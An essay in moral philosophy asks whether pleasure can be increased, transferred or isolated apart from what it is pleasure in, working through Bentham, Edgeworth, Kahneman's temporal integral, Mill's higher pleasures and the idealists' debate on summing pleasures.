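# Can Pleasure Be Separated from What It Is Pleasure In?

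## The question and the terms it needs

Pleasure, in the wide sense philosophers use, includes enjoyment, gladness, joy, liking and every other way of feeling good. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what it is and how much it matters. Hedonists think it is the only thing good in itself for a person. Jeremy Bentham, the best known of them, treated it as a quantity that a person can have more or less of, and whose source makes no difference to its worth. On this view, one could in principle increase pleasure, add it up, or produce it anywhere. Opponents reply that a person's enjoyment belongs to what she is enjoying, so there is no separate pleasure to increase or produce elsewhere.

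An example makes the dispute easier to follow. Ana has spent two years learning a cello suite. She can now play it through and enjoys doing so. If asked how much, she would say 6 out of 10. Her pleasure raises three questions.

1. Raising: could it go up to 8 while everything else stayed as it was, including the notes she plays, how they sound to her, and what she understands of them?
2. Transferring: could Ben have the same pleasure while he fills in a tax form?
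3. Isolating: could the pleasure exist with no music, and with nothing else that it was pleasure in?

A glass of wine might take Ana's pleasure to 8, but if it also stops her noticing her wrong notes, she is enjoying a rather different performance, and the wine hasn't raised her pleasure in the relevant sense. "The same pleasure" also needs care, because Ben cannot have Ana's own episode of pleasure. He could perhaps enjoy filling in his form at 6, as some people do, but that is a weak requirement. A stronger one is that he find form-filling pleasant in just the way Ana finds playing pleasant, though he hears no cello and has never learned to play one.

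### What a pleasure is about, and what brings it about

The object of a pleasure is what the person takes pleasure in, which for Ana is playing the suite. The content of an experience is what it presents to her, meaning how things look, sound or seem. When the opening tune comes back near the end, Ana hears it as a return. A newcomer might enjoy the same passage but hear only another tune. In *The Evaluative Content of Emotion*, Greenspan (2019) distinguishes object from content for emotions in general, following the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a phrase refers to and how it presents it. Fear refers to the thing a person is afraid of and represents that thing as dangerous.

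The cause of a pleasure is whatever brings it about. Ana slept well last night and would be enjoying the suite less if she hadn't, but her sleep isn't what she is enjoying. Often one thing is both cause and object, as the playing is here, which is probably why people confuse the two. Ellis (1970), in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*, examines the philosopher Anthony Kenny's test for telling them apart. The test is whether a sentence of the form "he felt this because of that" could be true of someone who did not know or believe the second part. A man can be melancholy because of liver trouble he has never heard of, so by this test the liver trouble is a cause of his melancholy and not its object.

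Ellis thinks Kenny's test for telling an emotion's object from its cause breaks down. Suppose a wartime leader believes that his generals are incompetent, broods on it, and hours later flies into a rage at his secretary for standing about. The generals' incompetence explains his rage only if he believes they are incompetent, so by Kenny's test it should be the object of his rage, but it looks much more like a cause. On Ellis's view, people can tell object from cause in some cases but not in others.

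Ana's case can go the same way. Suppose her teacher praised her this morning and she plays with more pleasure because of it. She has to know about the praise for it to have this effect. She may still be enjoying only the playing, or she may partly be enjoying the thought that she is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of enjoying a ride with someone, which differs from enjoying the reflection that one is riding with them. A person may have either enjoyment without the other. Similarly, the praise might have left Ana's pleasure in playing unchanged and added a second pleasure, in being good at it. A higher number on her scale would not show whether this had happened or her pleasure in playing had increased.

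### Pleasure, mood, happiness and well-being

Massin (2008), in *The Nature of Pleasantness*, points out that people use "pleasure" both for one kind of good feeling, distinct from joy or good mood, and for the whole family of good feelings that includes them. Hedonists need the broader sense, because if good moods did not count as pleasure, hedonism would leave out much of what makes a day pleasant.

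A mood is a background feeling that colours much of what a person does while it lasts. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025), in *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism*, describe Emily, who has been feeling down during a spell of gloomy weather, though nothing is especially wrong. One Saturday she wakes up cheerful. If a friend asks what she is cheerful about, "nothing" is a good answer. It would be a very odd answer from someone who had just said they believed something and was asked what it was. Whether moods like Emily's really lack an object is contested, but they plainly differ from enjoying a particular activity, since Ana can play at 6 in the middle of a low month. Moods and enjoyments also affect each other. For example, a cheerful person is more likely to find a chat with a colleague entertaining.

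"Happiness" is the most ambiguous of these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two uses, one for a state of mind and one for a life that goes well for the person living it. It is clearer to use "happiness" for the state of mind and "well-being" for the life that goes well. This also fits how most people talk, since about two thirds of people define happiness as an emotional state, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025).

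Philosophers disagree about which state happiness is. Some identify it with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, others with being satisfied with one's life as a whole. A third group identifies it with a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. These states don't always occur together. A deeply distressed woman might keep herself so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, but break down in tears whenever things go quiet. She may well count as happy on the first view, but she doesn't on the third.

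In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which someone in a neutral state of mind bites into a cracker and enjoys the salty crunch. Heathwood is inclined to say that this pleasure doesn't make the person any happier. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, accepts that the pleasure is itself a little happiness. If Heathwood and Haybron are right, taking Ana from 6 to 8 for an hour need not make her happier, and an argument that nobody can simply raise a person's happiness may not apply to the hour at the cello.

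Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good because of what it leads to. Heathwood tests which kind of good something is by imagining a person getting it without any of its usual effects. If somebody wins the lottery and immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, the win seems to have done them no good, so its value must have lain in what winning usually brings. Calling someone happy describes their state of mind, while saying that they are faring well is a value judgement. A scholar who thinks that only ignorant people are happy, and pities them for it, may be wrong, but the view is coherent.

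### Four things "inseparable" can mean

Someone who says that Ana's pleasure is inseparable from her playing could be making any of these claims.

1. The conceptual claim: the concept of pleasure requires an object. Nothing counts as a pleasure unless it is pleasure in something, as nothing counts as a debt without a creditor.
2. The constitutive claim: a pleasure is partly made of its object or of the activity the person enjoys. A tune depends causally on the player, who brings it about, and constitutively on its notes, which it could not exist without. On this claim Ana's pleasure depends on her playing in the way the tune depends on its notes.
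3. The practical claim: nobody can in practice change a pleasure without changing other things as well.
4. The value claim: how much a pleasure is worth depends on what it is pleasure in.

These claims are independent, though people who accept one often accept the others, and arguments for one are often used to support another.

Massin's *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* (2012) defends a version of the conceptual claim that goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, on which every pleasure has an object distinct from itself. Bodily pleasures are the hard case, because in a hot bath it isn't easy to tell the enjoyment from what one enjoys. If every pleasure must have an object, isolating is impossible. But an object distinct from the pleasure is not part of it, just as a creditor is not part of a debt. On this view, the conceptual claim would be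 true and the constitutive claim false, and for all this shows, Ben could take the same kind of pleasure in his tax form that Ana takes in her suite.

Suppose instead that enjoying an activity is a way of doing it, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure traces to Aristotle. Ana's pleasure is then a feature of her playing, so it could not occur in Ben's form-filling, just as her bowing could not. But this applies only to pleasures in activities. Emily's Saturday mood might still be a pleasure without an object, in which case the concept of pleasure does not require one, even though Ana's pleasure does.

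The constitutive claim also has a weaker reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* reports Eden Lin's proposal that a sensory pleasure has two parts, a sensation and a pleasantness distinct from it. If Ana's pleasure has a similar structure, the whole pleasure is partly made of her playing and would be gone without it. But its pleasantness might still go from 6 to 8 while the playing stayed the same, and a pleasantness just like it might accompany a tax form. Anyone who argues that nobody could raise Ana's pleasure because it is partly made of her playing therefore has to show that the pleasantness is also partly made of her playing.

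The practical claim could be true for now even if the conceptual and constitutive claims are both false. When someone heats the gas in a sealed, rigid flask, the pressure rises along with the temperature. But temperature isn't made of pressure, and in a flask that can expand, the temperature can rise without the pressure rising. Pleasure might be similar. If a better mood also changes what people find entertaining, then every available way of lifting Ana to 8 might also change how the suite strikes her, even if her pleasure is an entirely distinct feeling. A better drug could then overturn the practical claim, but no drug could overturn the conceptual one.

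The value claim rules out none of the three operations. Brentano held that pleasure in the bad has no value and is itself bad. Someone could agree with him about a bully's enjoyment and still think that its pleasantness is exactly like that of Ana's, and that one could produce it in anybody. Conversely, Bentham measured a pleasure's worth by its intensity and duration alone, and someone could consistently accept that measure and hold that every pleasure has an object and is partly made of it.

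### Hedonism and accounts of pleasure

Hedonism about well-being is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain or displeasure is bad. People also use the word "hedonism" for the psychological theory that humans pursue only pleasure, and for the theory that happiness consists in pleasure. Someone could accept either of those theories and still deny that only pleasure is good in itself for a person.

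The definition leaves open what pleasure is, and hedonists have given different answers. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz illustrate the main contrast with a cup of coffee. On a feeling account, the drinker gets pleasure from the coffee because of how drinking it feels, while on an attitude account she gets pleasure because she desires, likes or favours the experience.

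Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation. Feldman, also a hedonist, thinks it is an attitude that need not involve any feeling. The heterogeneity problem is the difficulty of finding any one feeling that all pleasures share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* replies that a hedonist can adopt whichever view of pleasure turns out to be plausible.

So a proof that pleasure is not a free-standing feeling would not refute hedonism. It would be a problem for a hedonist who also expects to produce pleasure by itself, regardless of what people do or understand. Hedonism also would not follow if all three operations were possible. Someone could accept that pleasure is fully separable and still refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies whatever experiences a person likes, because they think other things matter too.

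The value claim is a bigger problem for hedonists than the other three. If Ana's pleasure at 6 is worth more than an equally strong and lasting pleasure in a tax form because of what each is pleasure in, then the amount of pleasure does not determine how good it is for the person who has it. Feldman has developed versions of hedonism that adjust a pleasure's worth for whether its object is real or deserves to be enjoyed. Bentham's version can't make these adjustments because it values pleasure only by its quantity.

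## Pleasure as a quantity, and the objection that it is an abstraction

Bentham measured pleasure by its intensity and duration in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He also told his reader to consider how certain and how near a pleasure is, but these help in deciding whether to pursue it and don't make the pleasure itself greater. He listed fourteen simple kinds of pleasure, including those of the senses, skill, friendship, piety and malevolence, and thought a person could weigh any of them against any other.

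Multiplying intensity by duration requires a unit for each. Minutes will do for duration. For intensity, Bentham suggested in a manuscript that the faintest pleasure anyone can notice should count as 1, with higher numbers for stronger pleasures. He also had a rougher method using money. If a man is indifferent between some other pleasure and the pleasure of possessing a certain sum, the two pleasures count as equal. This method works only if people choose what will in fact please them more. The arithmetic is the same whether the intensity belongs to a sensation or to a pleasure distinct from the sensation.

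The economist Francis Edgeworth tried to give the unit of intensity a scientific basis. Psychologists such as Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt had been measuring sensations by the smallest differences people could notice, such as how much heavier a weight had to be before it felt heavier. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), reprinted with slight changes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure the same way. Every just-perceivable increase counts as one unit, whatever the pleasure and whoever has it. Suppose Ana's pleasure in playing her suite is six such steps above no pleasure, and her pleasure in drinking her morning tea is three. Ten minutes of playing are then as much worth seeking as twenty minutes of tea. Edgeworth defined a population's happiness as the number of people enjoying themselves, multiplied by how long and how much they do so, though comparing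 pleasures between people raises further problems.

Edgeworth did not show that the steps are equal. The smallest improvement Ana can notice in a mild pleasure might be much smaller than the smallest she can notice in an intense one, just as an extra candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a bright one. A light meter can measure how much the light changed, but nobody has such a meter for pleasure. Edgeworth called the measurability of pleasure an axiom and defended it as a practical one. He allowed that one might question whether a pleasure can have twice the degree of another. He needed a rule for trading intensity against time, and he compared it to the rules of probability, which people can follow while doubting that belief itself is numerical.

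### Adding up moments

Edgeworth also imagined a machine that would continuously trace the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface. Her happiness between two times would be the area between the trace and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, take up this idea and work out what it assumes. If u(t) is how pleasant things are for a person at time t, with displeasure counting as negative, her total pleasure from time a to time b is

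∫ₐᵇ u(t) dt.

When the level of pleasure changes only now and then, we can find the total by multiplying each level by the time it lasts and adding the results. Suppose Ana practises the difficult passages for 40 minutes and enjoys this at level 3, then plays the suite through for 10 minutes and enjoys that at level 8. Her total is 40 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 200, the same as for 50 minutes at a steady 4.

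The sum is meaningful only if zero on Ana's scale means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Suppose she compares 50 minutes of practice at 3 with 15 minutes of playing at 8. The totals are 150 and 120, so practice has the higher total. But if her neutral point is actually 2, the levels become 1 and 6, the totals become 50 and 90, and playing has the higher total. Kahneman and colleagues think that pleasure has a natural zero, as felt temperature does. Someone who puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. On their view, the neutral feeling is constant even though what produces it varies with the circumstances.

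To add up Ana's 50 minutes, we have to know how many times as pleasant an 8 is as a 3, so pleasure needs a ratio scale, like the scales for length and weight. A real zero isn't enough for this, because the numbers above it might give only an order. For example, a four-star hotel is better than a two-star hotel, but the ratings don't show that it is exactly twice as good.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that one can build such a scale from ratings that give only an order and a true zero, if comparisons between whole stretches of time meet three main conditions.

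- Adding a neutral stretch makes no difference to the total.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Given these and a technical condition about continuity, we can convert the ratings into values so that the better of two stretches always has the larger integral. The conversion is fixed except for the choice of unit. It uses duration to measure intensity. If 10 minutes at 8 are exactly as good in total as 40 minutes at 3, then an 8 has to count for four times as much as a 3, whatever number Ana wrote down. If a 3 counts as 3, an 8 counts as 12, and her 50 minutes come to 240. The original answer of 200 depended on the assumption that her ratings were already on a ratio scale.

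The last of the three conditions matters most for whether pleasure is separable, because it requires each moment to count independently of the others. Kahneman and colleagues accept that activities aren't independent in this way. Whether a strenuous walk or a book would make for the better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Their condition applies only to the pleasantness of each moment, which already reflects such effects. Ana enjoys the return of the opening tune because she has heard it before, so nobody could play her that minute on its own and expect the same 8. But the integral requires only that a minute at 8, however it came about, adds the same amount wherever it falls.

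It follows that the order of the moments doesn't affect the total. An hour that climbs from 3 to 8 has the same total as one that sinks from 8 to 3, provided each level lasts equally long in both. Many people would prefer the first. If that is because improvement itself feels good, the ratings already include that feeling. If they would prefer it even when the totals are equal, they care about something besides the amount of pleasure. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with treating moments as separable and with treating all times alike.

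People's verdicts on an experience don't follow the integral either. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues review, people held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 69 percent of the 32 participants chose to repeat the longer one. In a study of short film clips, some of them pleasant, the length of a clip had no effect on how people ranked it. The average of the most intense moment and the end best predicted their verdicts.

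Kahneman and colleagues treat these verdicts as mistakes. This is plausible for the cold water, since people in other experiments almost always avoided the longer trial when they chose between the two as hypothetical patterns of pain. But if the verdicts are mistakes, the ratio scale has a problem. To learn how many times as pleasant an 8 is as a 3, someone has to judge how much time at 3 would make up for a shorter time at 8, and unaided memory is a poor guide to that. She would have to compare the two deliberately, with the durations in front of her.

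Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where a separate value judgement has already identified pleasure and displeasure as what matters for evaluating an outcome, so the theory does not make them hedonists.

### Mill's higher pleasures and Haydn's oyster

John Stuart Mill grew up on Bentham's philosophy, but in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Bentham's measure had left quality out. To find out which of two pleasures has the higher quality, one asks people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, that one is higher. Mill expected them to choose the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling over those of the body, even if this brought them more discontent. Plato uses a similar test in the *Republic*, where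 the philosopher is the best judge of pleasures because he has tried the other kinds too. Gibbs (1986) notes that Mill repeatedly acknowledged a debt to Plato.

The words "any amount" are a problem for the integral, because if a mild pleasure has some positive level, however low, enough of it will exceed any finite total. Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) illustrates this with a story in which a soul waiting to be born may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will live to 77, write wonderful music, and be successful, cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only a mild bodily pleasure, rather like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

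Suppose Haydn's life averages 6 points of pleasure and the oyster's 0.1. Haydn's total is 77 × 6 = 462 point-years, which the oyster reaches after 4,620 years. If the oyster lives longer than that and only the sum matters, the soul should choose the oyster's life, though most people would still choose Haydn's.

A defender of the sum can say that most people are wrong because they can't grasp such lengths of time. They may imagine being bored, though the oyster never is. The finding that people neglect duration gives this reply only some support, because the participants who neglected it were judging from memory. The soul has both lives ahead of it and knows exactly how long each will last. Its position is closer to that of the people who chose between hypothetical patterns of pain, who almost always avoided the longer one.

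Someone who chooses Haydn can also accept that there is a quantity of pleasure at each moment. She can agree that a moment of Haydn's life is at 6 and a moment of the oyster's at 0.1, but reject the rule for combining moments and deny that any number of moments at 0.1 is worth a lifetime at 6. Or she may accept the integral as a correct measure of the pleasure in each life and hold that Haydn's life is better because of the music and the friendships. She would then have a reason to give up hedonism, but could still use the integral to measure pleasure.

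F. H. Bradley argued that Mill could not remain a hedonist, as he wanted to, because if a higher pleasure is better without being greater, the amount of pleasure no longer measures what is good. Mill could answer that quality belongs to the pleasure just as quantity does. Two paintings can differ in colour as well as in size, and someone who prefers one for its colours is still judging it as a painting. This would answer the charge that Mill values something besides pleasure, but it would somewhat weaken the idea that pleasure can come from anywhere. If the quality of Ana's pleasure comes from what she understands of the music, a drug that gave Ben as much pleasure while he filled in his tax form would not have given him a pleasure of the same worth.

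### A perishing series

In "Pleasure for Pleasure's Sake", the third essay of his *Ethical Studies* (1876), Bradley made a more general complaint against adding up pleasures. He was a British idealist, one of a group of philosophers who drew on Hegel and thought that a person's good lies in realising herself as a whole. For Bradley, an aim for a life has to be something definite that one can carry out. But pleasures taken simply as pleasures have no content. They form what he calls a "perishing series", in which each one is gone when the next arrives and none refers to the others. Such a series can't be a whole, so it can't be what a person is trying to achieve.

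The notes of Ana's suite also perish, but the suite is still a whole because each note has its place in it. Bradley argues that amounts of pleasure, considered apart from what she is enjoying, don't form a whole in this way. If the integral measures her pleasure, shuffling the pleasure levels of her 50 minutes into any order would leave the total at 200. Defenders of the integral think that treating all times alike requires this. Bradley would take it to show that the total has nothing to do with the shape of a life.

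Hastings Rashdall replied in "Can There Be a Sum of Pleasures?" (*Mind*, 1899). He wasn't a hedonist, since he thought that other things, above all virtue, were good in themselves. But he thought that one could add up pleasures in the sense a hedonist needs. One course of action can bring more pleasure on the whole than another, even though nobody ever enjoys the whole sum at once. People make such comparisons all the time, for example when they prefer a long mild pleasure to a short intense one.

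The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, himself an idealist, argues in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology* (1901) that the supreme good includes pleasure but isn't pleasure as such. He nevertheless defends adding up pleasures and pains as a usable guide to action, and denies that the idealists' own standard of perfection is one. He answers the complaint that pleasures perish by arguing that every good perishes as long as people live in time. Perfection or self-realisation would also have to appear in one state of mind after another. If an idealist replies that perfection is a common element in all those states, a hedonist can say the same of pleasure.

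This seems right about perishing, but it doesn't fully answer Bradley's point about wholes, since a life of self-realisation is supposed to have a structure and a total of pleasure has none. But a total doesn't need a structure. A town's rainfall for the year is the sum of what fell each day, even if the showers had no connection with one another. Bradley may still be right that nobody could sensibly organise a life around such a total. That would be a fault in pleasure as an aim, but the total would still exist.

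McTaggart also considers the objection that pleasure is a mere abstraction because nobody experiences pleasure as such, only particular pleasant states. He agrees that nobody does, but replies that no ship carries abstract wealth either. One carries tea, another butter, another machinery, and a merchant can still rank the ships by how much money their cargoes would fetch.

The comparison is a good answer to the objection, though it shows less than McTaggart may have wanted. He speaks of an abstract element present in all pleasant states, but tea and machinery need not share any ingredient. Their prices are comparable because buyers are willing to pay for both. Pleasures might likewise be comparable only because people like some more than others, even if they share no single feeling. The example of the ships shows that one can rank different pleasures by amount without isolating any pure pleasure,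 but it leaves open what is being measured.

Another idealist, J. S. Mackenzie, argued that people who think carefully about what they want will want continuous happiness rather than a series of separate pleasures. But continuous happiness has an objective content, in that it consists in living a certain kind of life and caring about certain things. Anyone who values it has therefore stopped valuing mere pleasure and is no longer a hedonist.

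The merchant can't get rich by shipping nothing in particular, so he always has to care about some actual cargo. It doesn't follow that he values tea, since he might be equally happy with butter if it fetched the same price. In the same way, a hedonist can agree that she has to be happy in some particular life and deny that she values the particulars themselves. One could test this by asking whether she would accept a quite different life with just as much pleasure in it. If she would, Mackenzie is wrong about her. He is right about her if she refuses because she wants this work and these friends, since she then values something besides pleasure. His argument works only if everyone would refuse for that reason, and the fact that happiness always has some content doesn't show that they would.

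### Whether intensities can be added

The objection that McTaggart took most seriously is that pleasures can't be added or subtracted. A two-foot plank and a three-foot plank laid end to end measure five feet, and the difference between their lengths is itself a length. Quantities like this are called extensive. Quantities that come in degrees, like temperature, are called intensive. Mixing two buckets of water at 20°C doesn't make water at 40°C. The strength of a pleasure seems to be intensive too, and the difference between two pleasures isn't a third pleasure that anyone could feel. If adding and subtracting make sense only when the difference between two quantities is another quantity of the same kind, there can be no sums of pleasure.

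McTaggart first points out that if pleasures can't be added together, we would have to give up much more than hedonism. Someone choosing between two dinners that cost the same and are equally wholesome can usually decide, and doesn't regard his choice as arbitrary. McTaggart thinks he must be adding up the pleasures of the different dishes. Bradley's followers could not avoid the problem by appealing to perfection instead. Suppose a boy could go to a school where he would acquire better manners and a purer Latin style, or to one where he would become more industrious and vigorous. To decide which school would make him more perfect, his parents have to weigh two improvements against two others, and improvements, like pleasures, come in degrees.

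McTaggart then argues that pleasures can legitimately be summed. When one pleasure is more intense than another, the extra intensity isn't *a* pleasure, because it couldn't exist by itself, just as it is meaningless to ask what a June day's heat would feel like with a December day's heat taken away. But the extra is still pleasure, since whatever makes a quantity of pleasure bigger must itself be pleasure. So if pleasure A is more intense than pleasure B, there could be a separate pleasure C exactly equal to the difference, and A would contain as much pleasure as B and C together. McTaggart says without hesitation that turtle soup gives him more than twice as much pleasure as pea soup. He would not say that any pleasure is 3.77 times as great as another, but he thinks rough judgements can still be about something real, just as a man has a definite height even when people misjudge it by an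 inch.

Bernard Bosanquet, an idealist closer to Bradley, answered him in "Hedonism among Idealists" (*Mind*, 1903). Bosanquet denied that one can treat intensive quantities like this, because a greater intensity isn't a smaller one with a piece added. So one can't infer from "this is more pleasant than that" that there is an extra amount of pleasure that some other pleasure might match.

Bosanquet has found the weak point in McTaggart's argument. The fact that one day is hotter than another doesn't show that its temperature contains the colder day's temperature as a part. McTaggart's appeal to ordinary choices doesn't prove that pleasures can be added, either. A diner might choose between two menus by imagining each meal as a whole and noticing which he would like better, without adding anything. Parents could compare two schools in the same way.

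But the integral adds stretches of time, each weighted by how pleasant it is. Time is extensive, so the intensities don't need to have parts. Farmers do something similar when they estimate how fast a crop will develop. For each day of the season, they take the number of degrees by which the average temperature exceeds some base, and add these up. If the base is 10°C, three days at 18°C and two at 15°C come to 34 degree-days. This sum doesn't imply that the field ever reached 34 degrees above the base, or that the heat of a day at 18°C contains the heat of a day at 15°C. It is useful because, within limits, a few warm days do as much for the crop as a larger number of cool ones.

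For pleasure, the corresponding claim would be that a short time at a high level can be exactly as good as a longer time at a low one. Edgeworth made this trade between intensity and time into a practical rule, and Kahneman and colleagues use it to construct their scale. Bosanquet's point about intensities doesn't rule out the trade, but it remains a separate question whether people can make it consistently. Someone who refuses the oyster's life at any length holds that some pleasures can't be traded this way.

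### Measuring without detaching

A stone's weight can't be removed from the stone or exist without it. Even so, we can weigh the stone, find that it weighs as much as a bag of flour, and work out what the two weigh together. In terms of the three operations, we can measure and add weights even though we can't isolate them.

If pleasure is like this, it might always need an object and still be a quantity. The abstraction objection would then be right that pleasure doesn't exist by itself, but it wouldn't follow that nobody can compare or add pleasures. A hedonist would be equally mistaken to conclude that because Ana can rate her pleasure, someone could produce it without the cello.

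The comparison also shows that measuring a quantity does not settle whether one could raise it without changing the thing it belongs to. A stone's weight and mass can both be measured, and neither can exist without a body. But the stone would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon with nothing in it changed, while its mass cannot increase unless matter is added to it. Ana's 6 could be like either. If her pleasure depends on something besides the music and what she hears in it, as weight depends on gravity, it might rise to 8 while the playing, the sound and her understanding all stay the same. If it is more like mass, it can rise only if one of those changes.

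## Whether pleasure is a separate feeling or a dimension of experience

Whether Ana's 6 can rise while the music stays the same depends on what she is rating. The obvious answer is that she is rating a feeling, since playing well feels good. Philosophers who accept this disagree about how the good feeling relates to playing and hearing the notes. Some think it is a separate feeling that accompanies them, while others think it is a dimension along which the experience of playing varies, as sounds vary in loudness. Both groups have to answer the old objection that pleasures don't seem to have any feeling in common.

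### The heterogeneity problem

Fred Feldman compares a sunbather on a quiet beach with someone drinking cold beer on a hot day. The sunbather's pleasure is warm, dry and drowsy, while the drinker's is cool, wet and invigorating, and Feldman thinks the two don't feel at all alike. Derek Parfit gives a more varied list in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including quenching a strong thirst, satisfying lust, hearing music, working out a puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. He denies that these experiences share any distinctive quality. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Feldman concludes that there is no feeling of "pleasure itself", which some philosophers took to be what hedonists value.

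If all pleasures shared a feeling, anyone who attended to a few of them should be able to notice it, but many people who try find no such feeling. The same people can still easily say which of their experiences are pleasant, and which are more pleasant than others. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, gives the example of eating bread. The first four slices are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and any more are unpleasant. These experiences seem to fall along a single scale, and it is hard to see what that scale measures if pleasures have nothing in common.

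Feldman's "warm, dry and drowsy" would also describe how lying in the sun feels to someone who was bored by it. So his example shows that sun and beer feel different, which nobody denies, but leaves open whether their pleasantness feels different. Parfit's list is harder to answer. Knowing that one's child is happy involves hardly any bodily sensation, so if it shares a feeling with quenching a thirst, that feeling can't be anything like a tingle or a taste.

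Some philosophers conclude that pleasures are alike only in the attitude people take to them, such as liking or wanting. Rem Edwards suggested that they share only a family resemblance, with no one quality common to all of them. Others say they notice a common feeling. Moen thinks that ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story all seem to have a kind of "positive buzz". Broi, in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, takes this disagreement as a sign that introspection can't settle the question. Although people can tell that an experience is pleasant, they can't easily tell how its pleasantness is related to the rest of it.

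### Pleasure as a separate feeling

Moen reads Bentham as holding that every pleasant experience has two components, one that varies in kind and another, the pleasure itself, that varies only in amount. He compares the pleasure to the reading on a thermometer. Sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes are very different, but a thermometer turns their effects into one number. In Ana's case, the sound of the cello, the movement of her arm and the satisfaction of getting a hard passage right would all affect a single level of pleasure, which she reports as 6.

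The evidence that Bentham believed this is fairly weak. Moen points out that Bentham described pleasure as accompanying, resulting from or being produced by other things, but he might have written this way only because he thought pleasures have causes. G. E. Moore is a clearer example. Aydede (2014) notes in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure* that Moore, early in his career, described pleasure as one definite, indefinable thing that is the same in all its degrees and kinds.

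If Moore was right, all three operations are possible in principle. The suite causes Ana's pleasure, but something else might raise it to 8 while the suite sounded exactly as before. The same feeling could accompany Ben's tax form. Since the feeling comes in only one kind, he would then find filling in the form pleasant in just the way Ana finds playing pleasant. The feeling might even occur in someone who was aware of nothing else.

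Critics reply that pleasures and pains don't seem to have two parts. Rachels (2000), in *Is unpleasantness intrinsic to unpleasant experiences?*, argues that unpleasantness belongs to the unpleasant experience itself. Someone who jams a finger feels a single pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in how good she feels. Moen accepts this argument but admits that it works less well for pleasures, which often seem to be everywhere rather than in one place.

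It may not work for pains either, because an experience with two components can seem like one. Broi's example is the flavour of a strawberry, which combines taste and smell. Nobody can separate the two just by paying attention, and people who are gradually losing their sense of smell tend to complain first that they can't taste things.

In 1941, the psychologist Karl Duncker asked what causes the pleasure of drinking wine. He accepted that the wine and the drinking are causes, but denied that the experience of drinking is a further one. In his view, the taste as the drinker experiences it is the pleasure, rather than the cause of a separate feeling. He may be right, but this is what a believer in a separate feeling denies, and it's not clear how drinking wine could settle the matter, since the drinker would notice that she enjoys the taste even if it caused a feeling of pleasure a tenth of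 a second later.

William Alston argued in 1967 that if pleasure were a feeling separate from the playing, a strong pleasure should draw Ana's attention away from the cello, but she is most absorbed in playing when she enjoys it most. Broi replies that Alston assumes bigger parts of someone's experience attract more attention. A feeling that grew slowly might attract very little, especially if her attention was already on something else.

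Mixed feelings are also a problem for a single scale of pleasure and pain. Moen suggests eating chocolate while pinching a finger. If both the pleasure and the pain are mild, one can feel them at the same time, but a single scale would show only the balance. If the chocolate is at +3 and the pinch at −3, the reading would be 0, the same as for someone who felt neither. The machine Edgeworth imagined, which traced a person's pleasure as one line, would have the same problem.

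Someone who believes pleasure is a separate feeling can say that a person can have several such feelings at once, rather than a single overall level of pleasure. Moen thinks the view would then lose the simplicity that made it attractive. But the arithmetic would be no harder, because 3 − 3 is still 0. The only difference is that the total wouldn't be something a person feels, and as Rashdall pointed out, a sum of pleasures doesn't have to be felt.

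In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2011) defends a more careful version. He thinks an experience is pleasant if it contains a distinctive feeling, which comes in tiny amounts scattered throughout the experience. If one person enjoys Bach and another doesn't, the first person's experience has these feelings all through it. Each is too faint to notice by itself, and they form different patterns in sunbathing and in drinking beer, so Feldman could easily have missed what the two have in common. Bramble suggests thinking of an orgasm, in which a great deal of the feeling arrives at once, to get some idea of what it is like.

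On this version, a pleasant experience contains the feeling and need not cause it. Bramble notes that eating a peach isn't made pleasant by a good feeling it happens to cause much later. This version answers Duncker's objection, since the pleasure is already in the taste of the wine, and Rachels's, since the unpleasant feelings can be in the finger itself.

But these tiny feelings are hard to test for. Broi complains that nothing supports them apart from the theory that requires them. Bramble points to cases in which people seem to overlook what they feel, such as Daniel Haybron's example of someone who has stopped noticing a whining refrigerator and realises how unpleasant it was only when it goes quiet. This suggests that people can miss a feeling. Bramble would have better evidence if people noticed a particular feeling disappear whenever they stopped enjoying something. Usually they notice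 only that they aren't enjoying it any more, which every account of pleasure predicts.

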